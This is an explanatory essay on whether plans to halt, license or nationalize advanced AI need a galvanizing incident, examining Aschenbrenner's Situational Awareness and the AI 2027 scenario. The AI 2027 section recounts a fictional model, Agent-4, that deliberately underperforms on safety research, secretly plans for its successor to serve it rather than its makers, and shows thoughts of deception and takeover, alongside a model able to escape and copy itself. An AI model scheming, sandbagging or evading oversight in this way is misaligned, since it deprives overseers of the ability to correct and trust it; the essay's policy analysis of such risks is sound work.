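# Do plans to halt, license or nationalize advanced AI depend on a galvanizing incident?

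## What a warning shot is, and why plans for state action might need one

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an alarming AI event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could move governments to act. Many AI companies openly say they intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several groups of researchers fear that superintelligence built with present methods could escape human control and cause human extinction, or could give a few people unchecked power. They want states to stop its development, license it or take it over. Any of these steps would demand a great deal from a government, and the main benefit would be a disaster that did not happen. Many people who work on AI policy therefore suspect that no government will act until something has visibly gone wrong.

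Five published plans set out such steps, or forecast them, in some detail:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, a date that Kannegieter (2024) gives in *AI Timelines and National Security*, and in it he forecasts a US government project to build superintelligence.
- ControlAI, an organization that campaigns for limits on AI, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, with measures meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
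- Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, and it ends, as 80,000 Hours puts it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.
- Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty to stop the race in November 2025: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.
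- Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, the six names that Tremlett (2026) lists in *AI 2040*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Incidents, milestones and the people they must move

Writers use "warning shot" in more than one sense. The topic page *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it narrowly as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about later ones, so an event that kills nobody does not qualify. The page uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that lets everyone know that everyone else has seen the danger. It also notes that people often use the three terms interchangeably.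 The broader sense, in which a warning shot need not be a global catastrophe, suits a discussion of politics better, because governments have sometimes changed course after events that killed dozens of people or none.

An incident can also be too severe to count as a warning shot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors to learn from it, so any useful warning has to come from a much weaker system. People would then have to infer the danger of a strong system from a weak one's failure, which they may not do.

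A trigger is the event or development that a plan's authors expect to make a government act. One kind is a warning shot, such as a harmful incident in which AI agents shut down a hospital network for three days. Another is a capability milestone, a visible advance in what AI systems can do that alarms or impresses people without doing harm. For example, if a model finishes in an afternoon what a research team had planned for a month, people who hear of it may be frightened or may want to buy the model. A near miss, such as a model copying itself to an outside server before engineers catch it, also does no damage, but it belongs with harmful incidents because the loss of control is what alarms people.

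The difference affects what a government would do next. A harmful incident can produce a backlash against further AI development, though it can also prompt calls for more AI as a defense. After a milestone, the temptation to build more AI is stronger. A defense minister who watches an AI system outfly every human pilot has a reason to spend more on AI and little reason to stop it.

The audience of a trigger is the set of people whose beliefs it must change, whether officials, legislators, scientists or the public. Political will is the readiness of those in power to accept the drawbacks of a measure. Belief does not always lead to political will. A senator may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse to vote for a law that would close a data center in her state. Scher and colleagues mainly emphasize belief. They write that the United States and China were not concerned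 enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but that if leaders and the public understood the risks, the will to act would follow.

### What each measure would ask of a state

A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, national or worldwide. In the worldwide version that Scher and colleagues describe, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run (the computation that produces a model) above 10^24 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, and would approve and monitor runs above 10^22. The ceiling is lower than the computation used for some models that companies had already released in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and watch any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, hardware worth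 about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also have to forbid some research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take roughly 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide halt would forgo benefits from better AI, hurt industry and financial markets, expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and end the American lead. A national halt would avoid the diplomacy but give up the lead for little benefit, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone.

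Licensing would legally require developers to get state permission before training or running advanced AI. ControlAI proposes a regulator that would issue licenses in three tiers for models above set thresholds of computation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the general approach approval regulation and compare it to how US agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. In the United States, the first obstacle is getting the votes in Congress. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it settles a question of major economic or political significance, and Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has such authorization over frontier AI, the most capable current models. They also doubt that a president could bypass Congress with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing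 industry in the interest of national defense, because its purpose is to secure supplies, not to restrict a product. Even with a statute, a new agency could take years to create, and its rules might lag behind the technology. Another objection is the burden on industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report the argument that governments should regulate uses of AI instead, which would leave developers free to experiment without "burdensome licensing regimes". A country that makes its companies wait for permission also risks falling behind one that does not, although Mark and Scher argue that controls on release would instead keep valuable technology out of rivals' hands.

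Nationalization here means state control of frontier AI development, by ownership, contract, compulsion or a merged project. A government could leave a company's shareholders in place and still direct its work through defense contracts or legal orders. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. He contrasts this with the licensing schemes and safety standards then under discussion, and thinks that no startup can handle superintelligence. He puts peak spending on the Manhattan and Apollo projects at 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product each, which is about $100 billion a year today according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.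 That was also roughly the yearly investment then committed to Stargate, a single data-center venture, so a government that spent on the scale of the atomic bomb would still have to absorb or direct the companies to get ahead of them. It would also have to win over or override their shareholders, and it would be answerable for whatever went wrong afterwards.

Nationalization looks strategically different from a halt because a state project promises an advantage over rivals, while a halt gives one up. The danger is that a rival responds with its own project. Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads Aschenbrenner's proposal as dependent on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. The first two conditions concern how impressive AI becomes. The kind of accident that might persuade a government to halt would cast doubt on the third, so it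 may also make nationalization less likely.

### Why an incident enters the argument

The costs above are certain and come early, and the companies, investors and voters who bear them will notice. The benefit depends on a forecast that experts dispute. Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They think a 10 percent chance should be enough to justify a halt, but admit that it has not been. Anyone who proposes such a measure has to explain what would change that, and an incident is the most obvious explanation.

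The idea also has some historical support. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a catastrophe. They cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which the United States created in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. But they conclude that governments should not repeat the pattern with AI, because a response after the event may come too late.

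A warning shot could matter in court as well as in the legislature. If the US government made AI research secret, Mark and Scher expect judges to treat the rule as a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) and to uphold it only against a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They think a licensing system would face an easier test, but that some judges may still find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract. A government lawyer would have a stronger case with a real incident to describe than with only a forecast.

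An incident may not be the only thing that could prompt state action. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an invention that makes AI systems take more initiative, a social effect of AI unrelated to superintelligence, or even their own book might unsettle people enough. Not every incident would lead to action, either, and one published framework has eight criteria that a warning shot must meet before it leads to effective action.

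### How a plan can relate to an incident

Some plans cannot start without a warning shot. For example, a law might allow an energy minister to cut the power to AI data centers only after an official inquiry finds that an AI system killed at least a hundred people. Ten accidents that killed nine people each would not allow her to act.

In other cases the author predicts an incident. For example, a forecast might describe AI agents emptying the accounts of a large bank in 2029, which leads finance ministers to put the AI laboratories under their central banks. If the theft never happens, the forecast is wrong, but ministers might still take over the laboratories for some other reason. The author may have chosen a bank theft only because a story has to include a specific event. Readers often have to work out for themselves whether a scenario's author thinks the incident is necessary for state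 action or merely likely.

A plan can also be designed to use an incident without depending on one. For example, campaigners might lobby for a treaty in ordinary times but keep a two-page emergency version, with willing sponsors already listed, ready for the week after an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda from May 2025, takes this attitude. It recommends work on humanity's ability to restrict or halt dangerous AI "if and when there is sufficient political will to do so", but leaves open where that will would come from.

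Finally, a plan's author may ignore the possibility of a warning shot. An engineer might write eighty pages on a licensing system, with fees, inspection forms and a tribunal for appeals, and open with "once the act is in force". The result could be an excellent guide to inspection, but the engineer would not have explained why a legislature would pass the act, or whether that would take an incident.

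These relations can overlap. A scenario may include both a predicted accident and measures that officials could adopt the year before it.

### Questions to put to each plan

Depending on the plan, the trigger for state action may be a disaster, a theft, a leaked document, a jump in capability or a patient campaign of persuasion. In some plans, it takes a close reading to find the trigger.

The size of a warning shot can be measured in deaths or money, but neither applies to a capability milestone. The kind of event can matter as much as its size. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon, after which AI companies argue that they must race ahead to build a better defense against pandemics. Even a very large event could therefore produce the opposite of a halt.

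Who must be persuaded to act depends largely on the measure. A US licensing law needs a majority in Congress, whose members answer to voters. A worldwide halt needs leaders in Washington and Beijing to act at the same time, and a shock that frightens one government may look like an opportunity to the other. A president and a small circle of security officials could begin a state-run project, though Congress would still have to fund it. Some of those officials would know of events the public had never heard about.

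If the trigger never comes, some plans still give governments a smaller program to carry out. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between states and adding the costly restrictions as political will grows. A plan whose every step depends on a shock gives governments nothing to do until one happens, and its supporters may come to hope for one.

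## Situational Awareness: a government project set off by visible AI progress

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects the US government to take charge of frontier AI because officials will see what it can do. His account does not depend on anyone dying. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors, until the company fired him in spring 2024. By his own account, which Philipp Dubach summarizes, he had sent the board a memo about security, and the discussions over his exit also covered his views on nationalizing AGI.

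The forecast starts from the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Aschenbrenner attributes the progress from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its GPT-4 in 2023 to this growth and to techniques that turn a raw model into a useful one. He likens GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He expects effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and finds it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies to do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. He expects this intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

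### How officials would come to believe it

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects officials and legislators to come to believe that AGI is close, that superintelligence will soon follow, and that the country with the best systems will dominate the others. He thinks money will help convince them. By 2025 or 2026, he expects AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving, while the largest companies reach valuations of $10 trillion. He compares the effect to the stock-market fall that made many people take Covid-19 seriously. If that is not enough, he expects AI agents to start automating software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028.

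In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that revenue would alarm anyone, since plenty of businesses take in $100 billion and nobody stays up all night talking about them. Aschenbrenner replied that what mattered was when the American security establishment and the Chinese leadership would realize that superintelligence decides national power, and he pointed to the intelligence explosion as the reason they would. So high revenue may get officials to pay attention, but they also have to accept an argument about what comes next.

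Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence will gradually bring leading scientists, executives and officials to a consensus, much as physicists came to accept that an atomic bomb was possible. Along the way, he expects the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. These demonstrations could badly frighten officials without hurting anyone, for example if a model broke into a replica of a power grid in a test.

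Aschenbrenner expects officials to conclude that AI will be a decisive military technology. Others might see the same test and want to stop building such models, and he does not explain why officials would reject that conclusion. He predicts that the mood in Washington will turn somber in 2026 or 2027, and that people in the Pentagon and in congressional briefings will ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects The Project to start between late 2026 and 2028.

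In Situational Awareness, few people need to be persuaded, and voters hardly appear. Much of the persuasion happens behind closed doors, so the decisive evidence could be classified. Situational Awareness mentions "key warning shots" once, as one of the things that the course of events depends on. In its account, they could change when or how the government acts, but it would act even without them.

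### Espionage as the likely trigger

If one event does set off a government project, Aschenbrenner thinks it is fairly likely to involve spying. He thinks China's infiltration of American AI laboratories will inevitably be discovered, and expects the discovery to be "a major factor in the ultimate trigger". Every member of Congress and every national security official would then have a strong opinion about how the laboratories protect their work.

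The security chapter of Situational Awareness describes two things a spy could steal. Model weights are the numbers that make up a finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for training better models, which Aschenbrenner thinks could soon be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing hardware. He predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He worries most about the theft of weights for a model that can do AI research, because China could use the model to start its own intelligence explosion.

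A theft of this kind would do no visible damage, but the United States would lose part of its lead. That favors a state project over a halt, because China would still have the stolen file even if American officials stopped their own companies. The officials would have strong reason to tighten security at the laboratories and speed up.

However, officials can react to a theft only if someone notices it, and Aschenbrenner's own evidence suggests that a careful thief might go undetected. He cites a US indictment alleging that a Google employee pasted confidential material into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not detect the copying at the time. Aschenbrenner thinks the man came under suspicion only because he made other mistakes, such as promptly starting companies in China.

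Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. That suspicion was public in 2024, but it did not produce a government project. To start one, officials would probably need proof of a particular theft, or a Chinese model that obviously relied on unpublished American methods.

### What The Project would be

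Aschenbrenner says AI researchers might end up working for the military, but he expects a less direct arrangement. The Defense Department could deal with AI laboratories as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the laboratories, the large cloud-computing companies and the government could form a joint venture. He predicts that the laboratories would merge "voluntarily", and compares this with the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. His quotation marks suggest he does not think they would have much choice.

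Congress would have to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner also wants Congress to act as a check on the executive branch, and suggests that the Senate confirm the most important officials. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where the government would vet and monitor them and restrict their freedom to leave. Private companies would still do more of the work than they do on nuclear weapons, where they may make components but may never possess a complete weapon. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian applications, much as Boeing used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

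Aschenbrenner also proposes that the Project include a close alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, which would contribute researchers, chips and industry. Other countries, including some that are not democracies, would share in the peaceful benefits if they gave up superintelligence projects of their own.

Although The Project is not a halt, its leaders could slow down. Aschenbrenner thinks a country two years ahead of its rivals could spend six months of that lead on safety research during an intelligence explosion. A country two months ahead could not spare the time, which is one reason he worries so much about theft. He is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, and complains that almost no one has worked out how to organize one. One later attempt to do so, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), includes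 risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, and procedures that let either technical staff or senior leaders call an emergency pause.

### Why he thinks licensing misses the point

Aschenbrenner calls proposals for licensing and safety standards a "category error". Under licensing, a private company would still build superintelligence. Its chief executive would control what Aschenbrenner expects to be the world's most powerful weapon, and a startup's security would protect its secrets. Aschenbrenner compares this to letting Uber improvise an atomic bomb.

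He also thinks regulators would be too slow, because he expects the situation to change every week during an intelligence explosion. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when safety tests are ambiguous and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Agencies that spend years on careful evaluations could not make that decision in time, and they might never see the reports.

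This is a good argument against relying on licensing during an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one against licensing beforehand. A law passed in 2025 could have required laboratories to adopt the security measures that Aschenbrenner says they lack. It would also have given the government staff who understood the technology, and he wants officials to have years to prepare. He does not consider licensing as a way to prepare for The Project.

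His objection also depends on AI developing quickly; he accepts that regulation may be appropriate if progress is slower. Kannegieter argues that the forecast of imminent AGI in Situational Awareness rests on assumptions that need further scrutiny, and anyone who agrees has less reason to dismiss regulators.

### Whether it is only a prediction

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He argues that the government will step in whether he likes it or not, and that the open question is when. His simplest argument is that federal officials would of course intervene if a laboratory developed superintelligence tomorrow.

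That is plausible if officials understand what the laboratory has done, but the forecast also requires them to understand it early enough and to respond by taking control. A president convinced that AI will decide future wars could instead buy it from several competing companies, or remove the rules that slow them down. Neither choice would merge the laboratories or put the government in command of them.

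The forecast is also vague about what would fulfill it. Aschenbrenner writes that the security establishment will become heavily involved "in one form or another". The prediction is safe if a large defense contract is enough, but much bolder if it requires a merged laboratory with trillions of dollars from Congress. Dubach found no sign of either the merger or the money as of May 2026, though the deadline had not passed.

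Much of the essay is advice. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner recommends a position he calls AGI realism, which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". He tells American laboratories to put the national interest first and rejects calls to pause AI indefinitely. The New Atlantis observes that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. Someone can honestly do both, but whether a government project happens depends partly on whether people believe the forecast.

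He calls The Project "inevitable", but in his closing chapter he describes the whole story as the single most likely scenario and expects to have gotten important parts wrong. His evidence better supports that more modest claim.

### If the government acts late or never

Aschenbrenner worries that officials will understand the situation only in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He would like them to start a couple of years earlier, because some of the preparation cannot be hurried. Protecting model weights from a hostile state probably takes many years, since it requires new hardware and differently designed data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort would involve, warns of similar delays with equipment. Companies in Taiwan fabricate and package most AI chips, and moving vulnerable supply chains to the United States would take years.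 A project that used existing components instead might install Chinese sabotage devices in its own data centers.

A government that started late would have to either continue and risk handing superintelligence to China, or stop until its security was ready and risk losing the lead. Aschenbrenner adds that strict security imposed all at once would slow research much more than security introduced in stages.

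Delays matter more during an intelligence explosion because AI advances so quickly. Suppose researchers and their AI systems make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. If Congress took four months to approve the money, they would make more than three years of ordinary progress in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, argues more generally that institutions will not have time for long deliberation or for trial and error.

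By then, officials might also know less about what was happening. Aschenbrenner expects revenue, products and public demonstrations to alarm them, but an intelligence explosion would take place largely inside the laboratories, and he notes that the leading ones had stopped publishing their advances by 2024. A company that kept its best model for its own research might reveal very little until the model was far ahead of anything on sale.

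Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the help of the company's employees, most of whom AI would have replaced. If so, a government that steps in late may have to bargain with a company more powerful than itself, a problem he does not discuss. His confidence that federal officials would step in is therefore hardest to justify in the case that worries him most.

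Aschenbrenner's plan would benefit more from an early shock than from a large one. Proof in 2026 that China had stolen one model might give the government two years to secure the next. A deadly AI-assisted attack in 2029 would frighten far more people, but by his timetable the intelligence explosion would already have begun.

Aschenbrenner offers no separate plan for a government that never acts, since he does not think this will happen. Without the government, companies could still copy the habits of secretive trading firms, and vet and monitor the few dozen people who need to know the details of each breakthrough. He thinks this could probably protect them from ordinary economic espionage, but not from a state that made theft its highest priority. He reports one security expert's estimate that China could still probably steal the weights of an AGI after a private crash program, and that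 getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a rival who got a few months ahead might stay ahead permanently. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a secret program might give the cheater a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

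If Washington stayed passive, private companies would keep racing, with somewhat better security. *Situational Awareness* describes superintelligence in the hands of startups as close to "praying for the best". It also has no plan for an alarmed government that decides on a halt.

### Whether the forecast helps cause the race

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), a reply posted on the EA Forum about six weeks after the essay, disputes that the essay is purely descriptive. Deogin thinks that by presenting AI as a contest with China, Aschenbrenner makes that dangerous contest more likely. The argument uses securitization theory from international relations. In this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees, which then justifies measures that would normally be unacceptable.

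The scale of a harm alone does not determine how people react. Deogin imagines a power plant whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighboring country. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. But if the plant's country fired a missile that killed five of the neighbor's people, an attack on the launch site would seem a real possibility.

Deogin reads Aschenbrenner's essay as teaching officials to see China as the main threat, and superintelligence mainly as something China must not get first. Deogin relies on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who studied dangers to all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer, and found that the great powers tended to fail to deal with such a danger when they treated it as a matter of national rivalry. This would be a serious problem for The Project, because Aschenbrenner wants its leaders to use their advantage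 to slow down when safety requires it. Leaders who believe that national survival depends on staying ahead may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. During the Cold War, for example, American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

A government project could also lead to war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let one country destroy another's nuclear deterrent, and he expects strong incentives to strike first. If the Chinese government believed this and then saw the United States start a huge state project, it might attack before the project succeeded.

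Other parts of the objection are weaker. Deogin suggests that AGI may be so expensive that it would take much longer to arrive without a government project, which would make a pause easier. But private companies have since committed sums on that scale, as in the Stargate venture. It is also hard to show that one essay changed government policy. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program for AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. But the commission has long worried about competition with China and might have reached the idea without Aschenbrenner. He did have a financial interest in being believed, because he was launching an investment firm based on his view of AI. That is a reason to check his forecast carefully, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

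His best reply is that officials in both countries will see the same evidence. He expects rapid gains in capability, soaring revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters to alert Beijing as well as Washington, whatever anyone writes about them. If he is right, keeping quiet would not prevent a race, and the American government would only start later, after more of its companies' secrets had leaked.

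This convincingly answers the charge that the essay would alert governments that might otherwise have paid little attention. It is less convincing about what governments do next, because officials can accept all of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI and still disagree about whether to race or negotiate. Deogin thinks negotiation is easier before superintelligence exists, while neither side can be sure of winning, provided that each can watch the other well enough to detect a secret project. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to cheat would be too strong. Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors could find a hidden AI program before it produced a decisive lead.

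## AI 2027: a government that acts after a theft and a leaked memo

Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spying might well set off a government project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which China steals a leading American model, and the White House responds by tightening security and racing harder. The people with the power to slow down only have to decide whether to do so eight months later, when an employee gives a newspaper evidence that a newer model is working against its makers.

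The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published the AI 2027 scenario on April 3, 2025. It follows OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival. OpenBrain's models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of its research. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, in which the same committee makes opposite decisions about the same evidence.

### The first briefings and the theft

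The US government first gets involved as a customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly contracts with OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research. The government later gains control over OpenBrain mostly by adding terms to this contract, without needing a new law.

China acts sooner. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalize Chinese AI research, and companies start sharing their methods with a group led by DeepCent. He does this because hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that China is losing the AI race and can no longer ignore it, not because of an accident or theft.

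In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection if it tried. The company does not release the model. About 50 officials know what it can do, including 15 in the White House and five at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider almost the only body able to stop the company. They think Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little.

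The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. Advisers from the technology industry warn the President against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in the contract. Agent-2's abilities have led the government to pay more attention to AI and take a little more control, but no one proposes to be more careful with the model.

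China steals Agent-2 the same month. With help from insiders, the thieves take under two hours to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The company discovers the theft almost immediately, though too late to stop it, whereas Aschenbrenner feared that such a theft might go unnoticed.

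The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a guarded site cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. DeepCent rushes to run the stolen model, while OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3. The government gains more control over OpenBrain's security and both sides speed up, but nobody suggests shelving Agent-2, even though it might be able to escape.

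The theft also makes a later slowdown harder. DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, but by the autumn of 2027 it is two months behind, partly because of the stolen Agent-2 and a spy who passed on the design of Agent-3. Opponents of a pause in October rely heavily on that narrow gap.

### May to August 2027: officials believe, and speed up

In May the President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that means. Most legislators, academics and journalists still underestimate how fast AI is improving, partly because they have no access to the newest models.

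The government again concentrates on security. Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must now get a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs. So do employees who sympathize with AI safety concerns, because the authorities fear they might become whistleblowers. Measures against Chinese spies have removed some of the people most likely to warn the public. Britain, which had an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, learns nothing about Agent-3, because the company counts only outside release as deployment.

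By July, OpenBrain's American competitors want regulations to slow it down, but the President is already on OpenBrain's side. The company then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators have just retrained Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons and found it frighteningly good at guiding amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. But the model resists attempts to get around its safeguards as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers, and it remains on sale. Aschenbrenner expected terrifying demonstrations like this to help convince officials to act, but this one changes almost nothing.

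In August the White House realizes that AI systems now do most AI research. Officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an enemy defenseless, and the President asks whether the AIs are on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. The administration tightens controls on chip exports, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, and wiretaps its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3.

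Officials also prepare for emergencies. If the American lead is in danger, they could use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centers of other American AI companies, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' leaders resisted. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centers. A much smaller group plans for an AI system going rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for any data center where someone detects "anything suspicious".

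Diplomats discuss a treaty that would let the United States and China halt research if they found evidence of rogue AI. China wants an arms control agreement, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because most U.S. officials would rather extend their lead. Without any incident, the U.S. government has thought of ways both to speed up and to stop, but it has put far more effort into speeding up.

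### The leaked memo

By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it. It is also misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to help design Agent-5 to share the company's goals. Agent-4 secretly plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead, and deliberately does some of its safety research badly.

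OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4 because it does better on some safety tasks when they disturb it with random noise, as if it had been putting some of its ability into failing. Tools that read signals inside the model also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover that its work gives it no reason to have. The tools sometimes raise false alarms, and each finding might have an innocent explanation. But together the findings worry the researchers enough that they write a memo, and the safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3.

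The company's leaders are interested but unwilling to act on circumstantial evidence when DeepCent is so close. Nobody uses the emergency shutdown system from August, although the memo surely describes something suspicious. The story also has no scene in which OpenBrain shows the memo to the officials who agreed to that system.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. People learn that the model shows signs of misalignment, could help make bioweapons, is highly persuasive and could do most white-collar jobs. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and safety researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and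 China, hold summits to demand a pause.

The reaction to the memo is strong partly because the industry was already unpopular. In July, 60 percent of Americans disapproved of OpenBrain and 25 percent approved, and many saw AI as a scheme to take their jobs. Some legislators who want to stop AI after the leak are worried about jobs rather than misalignment.

The White House had been nervous before the leak because AI progress kept surprising it. It now worries about misalignment, job losses and the power of a single private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, who manage the project together. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest. Then it tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has fixed the problem.

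At first, the leak leads to more control. Although millions of people now know about Agent-4, a committee of about ten will decide whether it also leads to caution.

### The same memo and two decisions

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 inside the company. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility if Agent-4 is misaligned. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead, unless the government attacked the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise: more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while work continues at nearly full speed.

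The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both, two changed votes determine what happens to humanity in the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public is just as angry before the race ending, and the members have heard the same warnings. No death or new intelligence from China accounts for the different endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders make a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the leaders are too easily convinced that the danger has passed. The chief executive's compromise may help explain this, since it lets a hesitant member respond to the memo without giving up the lead.

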